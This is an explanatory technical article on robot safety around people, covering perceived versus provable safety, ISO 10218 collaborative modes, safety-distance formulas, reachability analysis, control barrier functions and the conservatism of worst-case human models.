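# Perceived safety and provable safety in robots that work around people

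## What it means for a robot to be safe around people

Industrial robots spent most of their history behind fences, since the simplest way to stop a moving arm from hurting someone is to keep people out while it moves. Many robots now share space with people. Arms hand parts to workers on assembly lines, mobile robots carry goods through warehouses and hospital corridors, and self-driving cars share streets with pedestrians. Engineers try to prevent these robots from injuring people, and some try to prove mathematically that their robot never will. Researchers in human-robot interaction also study whether people feel safe near a robot, which doesn't always match whether they are safe.

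Suppose a worker at an assembly bench reaches past a robot arm for a box of screws. A laser scanner measures her position, and the arm's controller allows only movements that the arm can stop before touching her. The designers have proved this. The arm swings towards her shoulder, brakes hard and stops a hand's breadth away. Although it could not have touched her, she flinches, and for the rest of the shift she waits until the arm has finished before she reaches for anything.

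*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that varied a robot's speed and its distance from a person and recorded how often the person moved involuntarily out of startle or surprise. The experimenters treated a high rate as a sign that the situation was psychologically unsafe. A flinch can also have physical consequences, because a worker who jerks away from one machine may put her elbow into another. The International Organization for Standardization's technical specification *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) requires designers to consider the operator's stress, fatigue and possible reflexes.

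### Physical, provable and perceived safety

Physical safety is whether the robot injures anyone. Provable safety requires a formal guarantee, which is a proof that a stated safety condition holds whenever stated assumptions about the robot, its sensors and the people around it are true. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels with the robot, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, behaviour or bodily signals.

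Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, try to put the first and the last of these into one formula. Their safety score for a person near a mobile robot is

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}\left(\left[\frac{d - \left(s\,\frac{v^2}{2A} + D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between them, *v* is their relative speed and *A* is the robot's maximum deceleration, so *v*²/2*A* is the stopping distance. The sign *s* depends on whether the gap is closing or opening. *D*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest acceptable distance, such as 0.46 m, the edge of what psychologists call intimate space. *D*<sub>max</sub> is a distance that counts as fully safe, such as 3.7 m. The "clip" keeps the result between 0 (least safe) and 1 (safest).

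The terms inside the square brackets are all physical, while the exponent *ρ* represents the person. The three researchers estimated *ρ* from the ratings of 61 participants who either watched a simulated casualty-evacuation robot or rode on it. With no relative motion and a distance of 2.08 m, the score is 0.5 if *ρ* is 1, 0.25 for a warier person with a *ρ* of 2, and about 0.71 for a more relaxed person with a *ρ* of 0.5. Physical factors still dominate the formula, because the exponent can only rescale a value already set by distance and speed. A motionless robot four metres away therefore scores 1 for everyone, including someone it frightens.

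Physical, provable and perceived safety can each occur without the other two. Physical safety on its own is probably the most common case. For example, a delivery cart running unverified software may pass hundreds of people in a corridor without touching any of them, even though they feel unsafe and move towards the wall.

People can perceive a robot as safe when it is not, because they judge it partly by its looks. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot that looks soft may still injure people through high speed, inertia, stored elastic energy or a small, hard point of contact. Someone who trusts its soft appearance may stand too close.

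A robot's safety proof can hold while someone gets hurt, because the proof may not cover every kind of harm. Suppose the designers of a mobile robot have proved that it will always be at rest before any contact. It brakes to a halt in front of a woman running round a corner, and she falls over it. The proof still holds because the robot stopped before she touched it, but she has bruised her shin and doesn't want to meet the robot again.

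### Specification, model and assumptions

Every guarantee has three parts. The specification sets out what the robot must and must not do. The model is a mathematical description of how the robot and the people near it can move. The assumptions are the conditions under which the proof applies to the world. For the arm at the assembly bench, the specification might be that the arm is at rest before it touches anyone. The model would cover the arm's motion, its braking and the delay between sensing and reacting, and would represent the worker as a body that can move in any direction. The assumptions might be that the worker never exceeds a certain speed, that the scanner always detects her, and that the brakes deliver at least their rated force.

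"No collisions" looks like the obvious specification, but no robot can meet it unaided, because someone can always walk into a machine that is standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore ask when the robot would be to blame for a collision, and they prove a series of properties for wheeled robots on that basis:

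- Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Here every collision would be the robot's fault.
- Passive safety means that the robot never collides while it is moving. If contact happens, the other party ran into a robot at rest. The proof needs little knowledge of the other party beyond an upper limit on its speed.
- Passive friendly safety means that the robot also leaves others enough room to avoid the collision themselves. The proof now needs a lower limit on how hard they can brake and an upper limit on how long they take to react.
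- Passive orientation safety suits robots that cannot see all round. Such a robot answers for collisions at its front and sides, for instance, and whoever hits it from behind answers for that.

The robot on which the woman bruised her shin was passively safe, but Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may stop where the other party can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety fixes this by requiring the robot to leave the other party enough room to avoid a collision. To meet this requirement, the designer has to know more about people, and if a person reacts more slowly than the proof assumes, the extra room may not help her.

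A test covers only the runs that somebody carried out, whereas a proof covers every possible run of the model, even if there are infinitely many. But a proof cannot show that the model is realistic. Mitsch and colleagues claim that collisions for which the robot is responsible can never occur as long as the robot fits the model, and they describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that check safety on the real robot as it runs.

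Assumptions about people are the weakest part of most safety guarantees. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) consider it unrealistic to verify a complete system of human and robot, because physical systems are uncertain and people differ. They argue that engineers can still write down their assumptions, which "exposes the limits" of the guarantee. If a worker trips and falls towards the arm faster than the assumed speed, the proof no longer applies, but a designer who has written that speed down can at least plan for the case. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) also states that safety holds only under certain assumptions about human behaviour, and recommends running the system on top of other protective mechanisms that keep people safe if a collision happens anyway.

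People's behavior also changes after an engineer has modeled it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that operators grow less careful as they get used to a machine, cutting corners and passing obstacles more closely. An assumption that was true in a worker's first week may be false by her third month. And people vary so much in age, ability and background that there is no typical human to model. One response is to use a worst-case human model, which assumes only that a person stays within given physical limits and may do anything within them, including the most dangerous thing. A guarantee built on this model is hard to break, because it covers everyone who stays within those limits.

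### The collaborative modes of ISO 10218

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, records how factories settled these matters in practice. The 2011 edition of Part 1 described four techniques for "collaborative operation", in which a worker and a robot share a workspace. Universal Robots, a manufacturer of robot arms, explains them in its product documentation.

In a monitored stop, the robot holds its position while a person is in its zone, and a safety function checks that it does not move. The power can stay on, so work can resume once the person has left. In hand guiding, the worker leads the arm directly, using controls near its tool. These include an emergency stop and a three-position switch that permits motion only while she holds it halfway. The arm stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors (typically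 a laser scanner) detect a person approaching, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum protective distance. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the worker, but its design or control keeps the energy of the contact low enough to avoid injury.

The techniques differ in which part of the guarantee they change. A monitored stop and speed-and-separation monitoring are both meant to provide something close to passive safety, the first with a fixed zone and the second with a varying distance. Power and force limiting changes the specification to allow contact and forbid only harm. Hand guiding removes much of the uncertainty about what the person will do, because the robot moves only as she directs.

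ISO rearranged this list when it published new editions in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. Both keep three of the techniques under collaborative applications. The monitored stop is now called "monitored standstill" and is listed among the general safety functions. Universal Robots had expected this change, which is reasonable because a robot that stands still whenever someone comes near is hardly collaborating.

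| Mode | What protects the person | Part 1, 2011 | Part 1, 2025 | Part 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | No motion while she is in the zone | Clause 5.10.2 | Clause 5.5.5, as "monitored-standstill" | Clause 5.5.8 |
| Hand guiding | Motion only at her direction | Clause 5.10.3 | Clause 5.10.2, as "hand-guided control" | Clause 5.14.4 |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Enough distance to stop in time | Clause 5.10.4 | Clause 5.10.3 | Clause 5.14.5 |
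| Power and force limiting | Limits on the contact itself | Clause 5.10.5 | Clause 5.10.4 | Clause 5.14.6 |

Both parts have also dropped the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains that the robot is just one component of a larger interaction. An arm that limits its force perfectly may still be holding a sharp piece of sheet metal, and a proof about the arm alone leaves the metal out of the model. ISO makes a similar point about risk by comparing the handling of a small hot bolt with that of a large box of paper tissues.

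A3 (2025), the American trade association for automation, has published the new editions as the US national standard. In the European Union, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, they became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to conform with the legal requirements they cover. ISO limits the series to industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults, and excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public has access. The series therefore does not cover a robot in a shopping centre or a self-driving car.

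### When a stronger guarantee has a cost

A safety guarantee can be made stronger by forbidding more in the specification or by assuming less about how people will behave. Either change tends to rule out some movements that would have harmed nobody, a loss that roboticists call conservatism. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road that could take all day. Similarly, according to Pagliarani and colleagues, robots that only ever avoid contact may halt or back away so often that people cannot work with them.

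Proving a robot safe does not necessarily make it unpleasant to be around. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also argue that people trust a robot only if it is visibly safe, which may require a considerable safety margin. In that case, extra caution would help with both the proof and people's trust. Caution also need not stop a robot from moving. In addition to their safety results, Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robots can still reach a destination and get through intersections.

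The worker at the bench fits neither pattern. Her robot arm was not too cautious, but she still flinched. The designers could have made it brake earlier and more gently under the same guarantee, and she might not have noticed the braking. To work out when a stronger guarantee makes a robot worse to be around, we therefore have to separate the drawbacks of the guarantee itself from those of a clumsy way of meeting it.

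## How a worst-case guarantee is computed

The designers of the arm at the assembly bench could prove in several ways that it would stop in time. They could draw a fixed zone around the arm and stop it when anyone stepped inside. They could have the controller check each small movement against everything the worker might do before the arm came to rest. Or they could treat the arm and the worker as opponents in a game and compute every situation in which the arm can still avoid hitting her, whatever she does. All three methods use a worst-case human model and can provide passive safety, but they differ in how much harmless movement they forbid and how much computation they need.

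### A fixed safety distance

A monitored stop needs one number, which is how far from the robot's workspace a person must be when the robot starts to brake. Engineers calculate it with a formula from the standard ISO 13855:

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

*S* is the safety distance, and *K* is the highest speed at which a person might approach. *T* is the total time from when she crosses the edge of the zone until the robot stops. *C* is how far she can get into the zone before the sensor detects her. *C* matters for a light curtain, for instance, because a hand can slip between two beams.

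In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues applied the formula to a small six-joint arm, assuming that a person moves at up to 2.0 m/s. The longest stop anywhere on the arm's path took 174 milliseconds. Sensing and computing added 12 milliseconds: 4 for the camera, 5 for the tracking software, 1 for transmission and 2 for the control cycle. The total delay was 0.186 s. Their cameras tracked reflective markers on the person's body and had no gaps like those in a light curtain, so *C* was zero.

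$$S = 2.0 \times 0.186 + 0 = 0.372\ \text{m}$$

In 0.186 seconds, a person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 37.2 cm. If the zone extends that far beyond the arm's workspace, she cannot reach the workspace before the arm has stopped. Any extra delay makes the zone larger. A camera system that needed 100 milliseconds instead of 12 would increase *T* to 0.274 s and the safety distance to 54.8 cm.

Engineers can check a fixed zone easily, but the zone stays the same whatever the arm is doing. Pereira and colleagues drew a box around everywhere the arm could go and enlarged it by the safety distance. The arm has to stop for a hand at the left end of this box even if it is working at the right end, or is moving so slowly that it could stop in a fraction of 174 milliseconds, and most of these stops are unnecessary.

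### Checking each movement in advance

As an alternative, Pereira and colleagues developed a verified form of speed and separation monitoring. The arm carries out no movement until the controller has verified it, and it always has a verified fail-safe manoeuvre ready. In every control cycle, the controller goes through the following steps:

1. While the arm carries out its current movement, the controller proposes the next short piece of the planned path, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes the arm to rest.
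2. It computes the robot's reachable set, which contains every place the arm could occupy from now until the end of that manoeuvre.
3. It computes the person's reachable set for the same period.
4. If the two sets do not meet, the controller adopts the proposal. If they meet, it discards the proposal, and the arm carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that the controller verified in the cycle before.
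5. While the arm brakes, the controller keeps proposing ways to return to the planned speed, and it verifies each of them in the same way.

The controller changes the arm's speed along its path but not the path itself. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this may make the arm more predictable, since people know where it will move. Keeping the path fixed also keeps the computation short, because the controller doesn't have to search for a new path.

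The sets must never be too small, so the controller builds them from simple shapes that are slightly too large. It encloses each link of the robot's arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. To cover the link's movement, it treats the path of each end as a straight line, then thickens the capsule by an upper bound on how far the true path can deviate from that line. It models the person as two spheres for the hands and five capsules, one for each forearm, one for each upper arm, and one for the torso and head.

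Pereira and colleagues assume only that the person moves no faster than 2.0 m/s, so each shape representing the person grows by 2 mm for every millisecond of prediction. If the proposed plan takes 170 milliseconds to stop the arm, the prediction has to cover 182 milliseconds, including the 12 milliseconds of delay, and each shape grows by 36.4 cm. If the arm is moving slowly and can stop in 50 milliseconds, each shape grows by only 12.4 cm. The arm can therefore work quite close to a person as long as it moves slowly.

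In practice the arm runs at full speed when the person is far away and stops when she is very close. At distances in between, proposals alternately pass and fail the check, which keeps the arm at a reduced speed. In the researchers' user study, the arm stood idle for 36 per cent less time than with the fixed zone. Designers can make the slowing smoother by lowering the limits on how sharply the joints accelerate, but each stop then takes longer, so the arm has to start braking earlier.

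The proof is by induction, with each step relying on the one before. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. In each cycle it either adopts a plan that has just passed the check or continues with an older plan that passed earlier. The older check used an older measurement of the person, but it still holds because it covered everywhere she could get to before the arm was at rest. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, even if the computer is too slow to find a new plan in time, because the arm then carries out the old one.

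The method checks only whether the robot can avoid danger by braking along its planned path. It therefore rules out any situation where braking would come too late, even if a wheeled robot might stay safe by swerving.

### A game against the worst-case person

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers every manoeuvre the robot could make, rather than one prepared in advance. It models the encounter as a two-player game in which the robot tries to stay safe and the person tries to make it fail. Workers are not expected to try to get hit, but a robot that can stay safe against someone who does can also stay safe around someone who is careless or unlucky.

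The solution of the game is a number *V* for every possible situation. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the equation for it in a form where time advances in steps. This is the Isaacs equation, after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u_R \in \mathcal{U}_R}\ \min_{u_H \in \mathcal{U}_H} V\big(f(x, u_R, u_H)\big) \right\}$$

- *x* is the state, meaning the positions and speeds of both robot and person.
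- *g*(*x*) is the safety margin at this moment, for example the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. A negative value means that the robot has already failed.
- *u*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's action, which it chooses from the set *U*<sub>R</sub> of everything its motors and brakes can do.
- *u*<sub>H</sub> is the person's action, from the set *U*<sub>H</sub> of everything the worst-case human model permits.
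- *f*(*x*, *u*<sub>R</sub>, *u*<sub>H</sub>) is the state one step later.
- *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from *x* onwards if the robot always acts as well as possible and the person as dangerously as possible.

In the equation, the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come. The minimum over the person's actions is inside the maximum over the robot's, so the person chooses after seeing the robot's choice, which gives her the advantage.

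Suppose a delivery cart rolls towards a person along a corridor divided into cells. At each step the cart can change its speed by one, up to a top speed of three cells per step, and then it moves that many cells. The person can stand still or walk one cell in either direction. The cart fails if it is moving with less than one cell between them, so while it moves, *g* is the gap minus one. We only require passive safety, so a cart at rest cannot fail, and we give it a fixed margin of 10.

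Let *d* be the gap in cells. At speed 1 the cart can stop in the next step, so only the present gap matters and *V* = *d* − 1. At speed 2 the cart must first slow to speed 1. As it does, it rolls one cell and the person may come one cell closer, so *V* equals the speed-1 value for a gap of *d* − 2, which is *d* − 3. At speed 3 the cart rolls two cells while slowing to speed 2 and the person may come one cell closer, so *V* equals the speed-2 value for a gap of *d* − 3, which is *d* − 6. The cart therefore needs a gap of at least one cell at speed 1, three at speed 2 and six at speed 3.

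At speed 3 with a gap of five cells, *g* is 4 and nothing has gone wrong yet, but *V* is −1. Even if the cart brakes as hard as it can, a person who keeps walking towards it can reduce the gap to two cells and then to none before the cart stops. If the gap had been six cells, the same braking would have been enough.

In general, if *V*(*x*) is zero or more, both terms in the equation are too, because *V* is the smaller of them. Because the first term is not negative, the robot is not failing now. Because the second is not negative, the robot has at least one action that keeps *V* at zero or more, whatever permitted action the person takes. The same reasoning applies to every later state, so a robot that keeps choosing such actions never fails. If *V*(*x*) is negative, the person can answer every robot action with one that keeps *V* negative, and can eventually force a failure.

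The states where *V* is at least zero form the largest safe set under the chosen specification and assumptions. Engineers can use this set to tell whether a robot refuses a movement because of the guarantee itself or because of the method used to meet it. If *V* would still be positive after the movement, a better method could allow it under the same guarantee. No method could allow a movement that would make *V* negative without a weaker specification or stronger assumptions about people.

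To find *V*, a computer can start with *V* = *g* at every state and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass extends the look-ahead by one step, and the computer stops when the values no longer change. In continuous time, the same idea leads to a partial differential equation. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) solve it for a simulated car on a race track with no opponent. They find that a look-ahead of five seconds is enough, and that the safe region shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as the car's speed increases.

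### Safety filters and control barrier functions

The controller that performs a robot's task may be far too complicated to prove safe, so engineers usually put a separate safety filter between it and the motors. Wang and colleagues describe a filter as having a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for how to intervene. The proof depends only on the filter and its assumptions, so the task controller can be anything, including a neural network.

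Under the simplest rule, the filter allows the proposed action if *V* will still be at least zero afterwards, whatever the person does. Otherwise, it switches to the safest available action, which is the one with the highest guaranteed *V*. Wang and colleagues call this the least restrictive filter in principle, because it overrides the task controller only when the proposed action fails this test. They also warn that it can make the robot's motion erratic when the task controller keeps moving the robot towards the boundary of the safe set.

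Suppose the cart in the corridor is moving at speed 2, seven cells from a person who happens to stand still, and its task controller always asks to go faster. With a switching filter, its speed runs 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, because the filter brakes as hard as possible whenever it refuses a request, and the braking makes room for the cart to speed up again. If the filter instead chose the permitted speed closest to the requested one, the sequence would be 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. Both filters meet the same guarantee and stop the cart two cells from the person, but the cart lurches towards her with the switching filter and slows down steadily with the other.

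Control barrier functions build this gentler kind of correction into the proof. A control barrier function *h* is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary, and it limits how fast the robot may approach that boundary:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes when the robot takes action *u*, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. If *h* is a margin in metres and *γ* is 1 per second, the margin may shrink at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m. At zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that always shrinks the margin at the maximum allowed rate approaches the boundary but never crosses it.

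In each control cycle, the filter looks for the action closest to the one the task controller wants:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

For many robots this computation is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that can be solved fast enough for real-time control. To cover the worst case, the condition has to hold for every movement the person might make. The proof that the robot stays in the safe set relies on Nagumo's theorem, which takes the place of induction in continuous time. Roughly, it is enough to check that at every point on the set's boundary the robot has some action that doesn't take it outside the set.

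The hard part is finding a valid *h*. Wang and colleagues note that there is no general method. One standard construction ignored the limits on their racing car's acceleration and turning, so it marked as safe many states from which the car could not stay on the track. Other constructions are valid but give a smaller safe set than *V* does, so the robot is more cautious than it has to be. Designers can also start from a known fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to rest, and simulate it forward from the current state. This is close to what Pereira and colleagues do with their robot arm, except that the filter can correct the motion gradually.

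Control barrier functions don't always produce gentle motion either. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard ones myopic because they use only the present state and may therefore intervene late and abruptly. A car approaching a bend, for example, needs to brake well before it is near the edge of the road. The paper uses a control barrier value function, which combines the look-ahead of *V* with the gradual limit of a barrier function.

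### What would void the proof

All of these proofs use induction, so their assumptions must hold at every step. If an assumption fails even once, the next step of the induction no longer follows.

With the fixed zone, a small error in the assumptions can let a person enter the workspace before the arm stops. If she moves at 2.5 m/s instead of the assumed 2.0, she covers 46.5 cm in the 0.186 seconds the arm needs to stop, so she can be 9.3 cm inside the workspace while the arm may still be moving. If sensing and computing take 50 milliseconds instead of 12, a person at the assumed speed can get 7.6 cm further than the designers allowed for.

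A missed detection is worse, because the system computes no reachable set for a person the sensors overlook. Pereira and colleagues have the arm carry out its fail-safe manoeuvre whenever the system detects a sensor fault or cannot confirm that it has found everyone nearby. This doesn't help if the sensors miss someone and the system detects no problem.

A broken assumption does not necessarily lead to a collision. If *V* falls below zero, a worst-case person could force a failure, but most people are not trying to. The filter can also keep choosing the safest action available, but the designers can no longer prove that this action will prevent a failure.

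Assumptions about the robot can also fail. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested what happens when a filter's proof assumes continuous time but the robot updates its commands only at intervals. He simulated a small car driving at 0.3 m/s past four round obstacles, with a task controller that deliberately ignored them. The car had perfect knowledge of its position and an exact model of its own motion. A switching filter should have kept it safe in every run. But with updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions, because the car could leave the safe set between updates.

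Borquez then made the filter intervene earlier, at any state from which the car could reach the unsafe region within one update. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. He also offers a proof that the earlier switch guarantees safety, but the remaining collisions show that the proof has a gap. It assumes that the fallback controller can change its command at any instant once it takes over, but in the simulation the controller had to wait for the next update. Borquez acknowledges that the method gives no guarantee. Most of the collisions were shallow. The typical overlap with an obstacle was between 6 and 16 mm, less than the 2 cm spacing of the grid on which he had computed *V*, so some collisions may come from the grid as well as from the timing.

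### Where exact computation stops

Computers usually find *V* on a grid, with one stored value for every combination of positions and speeds. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives an example with 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 values, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which take up several terabytes. An arm has at least two variables per joint, one for its angle and one for its speed, so a six-joint arm has at least 12. A grid for 12 variables would have about 10<sup>24</sup> points, and including the person would add more variables.

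Estimates from 2026 put the practical limit at about six variables. Wang and colleagues consider six or fewer manageable on standard hardware, or more if the problem has a structure that lets engineers split it up. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the limit at roughly five or six and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers mostly run these computations in advance.

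Computing *V* is already difficult with six state variables. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), researchers had to use a coarser grid to compute it for a vehicle with that many, and the computation still took more than 115 hours on a powerful computer. The vehicle then crashed before finishing a three-lap trial because the values between the stored grid points were too imprecise. The researchers were comparing this method with one of their own, so they had little reason to tune it for the best result. Even so, the crash shows that these computations are not truly "exact". As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out, every grid method is approximate, and an exact answer would require an infinitely fine grid.

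Faster hardware has helped with small problems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that can recompute *V* while the robot is moving. It solves a standard pursuit game between two vehicles in about 9 milliseconds. The game needs only three variables, because it describes one vehicle's position and heading relative to the other's. This speed is useful because a stored solution goes out of date when conditions change, such as when a road becomes slippery.

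With four variables, the solver takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. On a finer grid of 51 points per variable, it takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen describe four variables as the limit for this kind of use. As they put it, "we only move the constants", and computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

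Engineers can avoid the grid if they stop searching for the best possible response. The method of Pereira and colleagues checks one braking manoeuvre at a time, and the computation needed to enclose the arm grows only in proportion to its number of joints. It can therefore run every 2 milliseconds on a six-joint arm. According to Wang and colleagues, methods that track sets of states in this way can scale much better than grids, but they overestimate which states the system could reach, and the overestimate can grow over longer predictions. These methods also verify one particular controller and don't find the largest safe set. A robot that uses them will sometimes stop when it had a safe alternative.

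When a large system needs *V* itself, researchers train a neural network to approximate it. One common method penalises the network wherever its output violates the differential equation for *V*. Dallas and colleagues explain that such networks need a lot of data, because the states that matter most lie close to the boundary of the safe set and random sampling seldom finds them. They therefore calculated trajectories that only just avoid failure and trained a network on those. Their model of a racing car had eight state variables, and the resulting filter needed about 3 milliseconds per decision. It failed less often than a filter trained on random samples, but this does not prove that it is safe.

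Hu states plainly that neural safety filters come with no guarantee for the system they control. A network may output a positive *V* for a state from which the robot cannot stay safe, and nothing in the training rules this out. Researchers can test the filter afterwards in simulation and draw a statistical conclusion. Hu describes a method by Lin and Bansal that uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning a sample of past results into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The method starts the robot from *N* randomly chosen states that the network considers safe and counts how many runs fail. If none do, the failure probability is at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *β*, provided that

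$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$$

For example, 688 runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of such runs would fail. To lower that limit to one in ten thousand, the designers would need about 69,000 failure-free runs. Lin and Bansal developed the test for a robot on its own. When the robot shares its space with a person, the simulation must also model the person, and the result depends on whether the simulated person is as dangerous as a real one could be.

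## Why worst-case assumptions make robots slow, evasive or immobile

A robot designed around a worst-case human model must always allow for the most dangerous thing a person could do, even though people rarely do anything dangerous. It has to keep the same distance from a worker who is reading a label as from one who is about to lunge at it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that early work on safe human-robot interaction guarded against worst-case human decisions in this way, and that the resulting robots may be overly conservative.

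### How much clearance a moving robot needs

The figures in this example are illustrative arithmetic and do not describe a real machine. A mobile robot travels at 1 m/s towards a person who can move at up to 2 m/s. It needs 0.2 seconds to sense her, compute a response and apply its brakes, and it then slows down at 1 m/s². Passive safety requires it to be at rest before she can reach it, so the clearance *D* between them must be more than

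$$D = K\left(T + \frac{v}{b}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

*K* is the person's top speed, *T* is the delay, *v* is the robot's speed and *b* is its braking deceleration. This is the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use in their proof of passive safety, simplified for a robot that holds its speed during the delay. With the numbers above,

$$D = 2(0.2 + 1) + 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.1\ \text{m}$$

The robot covers only 0.7 m of this distance. The other 2.4 m allows for the person moving towards it for 1.2 seconds. Her reachable set in that time is a disc with a radius of 2.4 m and an area of about 18 m², and the robot must come to rest outside it.

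| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Required clearance | Area of the person's reachable disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 3.1 m | 18.1 m² |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 1.63 m | 6.2 m² |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.45 s | 0.98 m | 2.5 m² |
| Close to zero | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m² |

Slowing down reduces the clearance a robot needs, but never to zero. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.4 m, because the person can cover that distance before the brakes respond. If she is closer than that, a robot at rest is not allowed to start. A robot that accelerates quickly needs more room, and at 1 m/s² the full formula of Mitsch and colleagues gives 0.84 m.

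### Where the caution comes from

Most of the 3.1 m comes from the assumption that the person can move at top speed in any direction at any moment. Liu, Roehm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* that this assumption puts a circular zone around the robot and rules out places that seem usable, such as the space beside or behind someone walking. They estimated from video of a Zurich street that walking pedestrians accelerate at no more than about 0.6 m/s². Within that limit, a person starting from a standstill can cover only 0.43 m in 1.2 seconds, compared with the 2.4 m in the example.

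The assumption is much more realistic for hands. Fujii and Pham (2023), in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees*, cite hand accelerations of up to 6 m/s², enough to take a hand from rest to 2 m/s in a third of a second. Sudden movement from any direction is therefore a more reasonable assumption for a robot arm at a workbench than for a delivery robot in a corridor.

The second source of caution is the robot's stopping time, since the person's disc grows until the robot stops. Doubling the braking strength in the example would reduce the clearance from 3.1 m to 1.85 m, while halving it, perhaps because the floor is wet, would increase the clearance to 5.6 m. A designer who cannot rule out a wet floor has to use the larger figure on dry floors too, and has to assume that the person lunges when the brakes are weakest.

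Some planners look further ahead than the braking time. They compute everywhere a person could be in future (her reachable set) and plan a route that avoids all of it. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, criticise such methods for ignoring the robot's ability to respond on the way. After ten seconds at 2 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 20 m, so a robot that required a ten-second route outside her reachable set would seldom find one indoors. A robot that only has to be able to brake can ignore everything after the first 1.2 seconds.

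Even a short sensor delay adds a lot to the required clearance, because the robot and the person both keep moving during it. In the example, a delay of 0.2 seconds accounts for 0.6 m of clearance, and each further tenth of a second adds 0.3 m. Measurement errors add to this, so a robot that knows its own position only to within 10 cm needs another 10 cm of clearance.

Simplifying the shape of the region a robot must keep clear can make it much more cautious without making anyone safer. For the robot in the example, the exact region that must be free of people is a disc of 18.1 m² around its stopping point, which lies 0.7 m ahead. The disc extends 3.1 m in front of the robot but only 1.7 m behind it. A simpler rule might require 3.1 m in every direction, which increases the area to 30.2 m². Mitsch and colleagues simplify further in their basic proof by measuring distance separately along two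 axes, which turns the circle into a square of 38.4 m². Both simpler rules would make the robot brake for a person standing 2.5 m behind it, who is in no danger.

Mitsch and colleagues also give the example of a robot circling at 4 m/s on a track 2 m in circumference. In one second it travels 4 m, so a rule based on distance travelled adds 4 m to the clearance, even though the robot never gets more than about 0.64 m from where it started. They fixed this by measuring the distance from the obstacle to the robot's actual path, and they proved the new rule safe as well.

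Each additional person adds a reachable set, and the robot has to stop outside all of them. At one person per 10 m², the discs for a robot moving at 1 m/s have a combined area 1.8 times that of the floor. Because the discs overlap, about 16 per cent of the floor stays free if people are scattered at random. Designers restrict the robot further when they assume the same maximum speed for everything that might move. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which each obstacle has its own maximum speed, so the robot doesn't have to assume that a parked pallet could move at walking pace.

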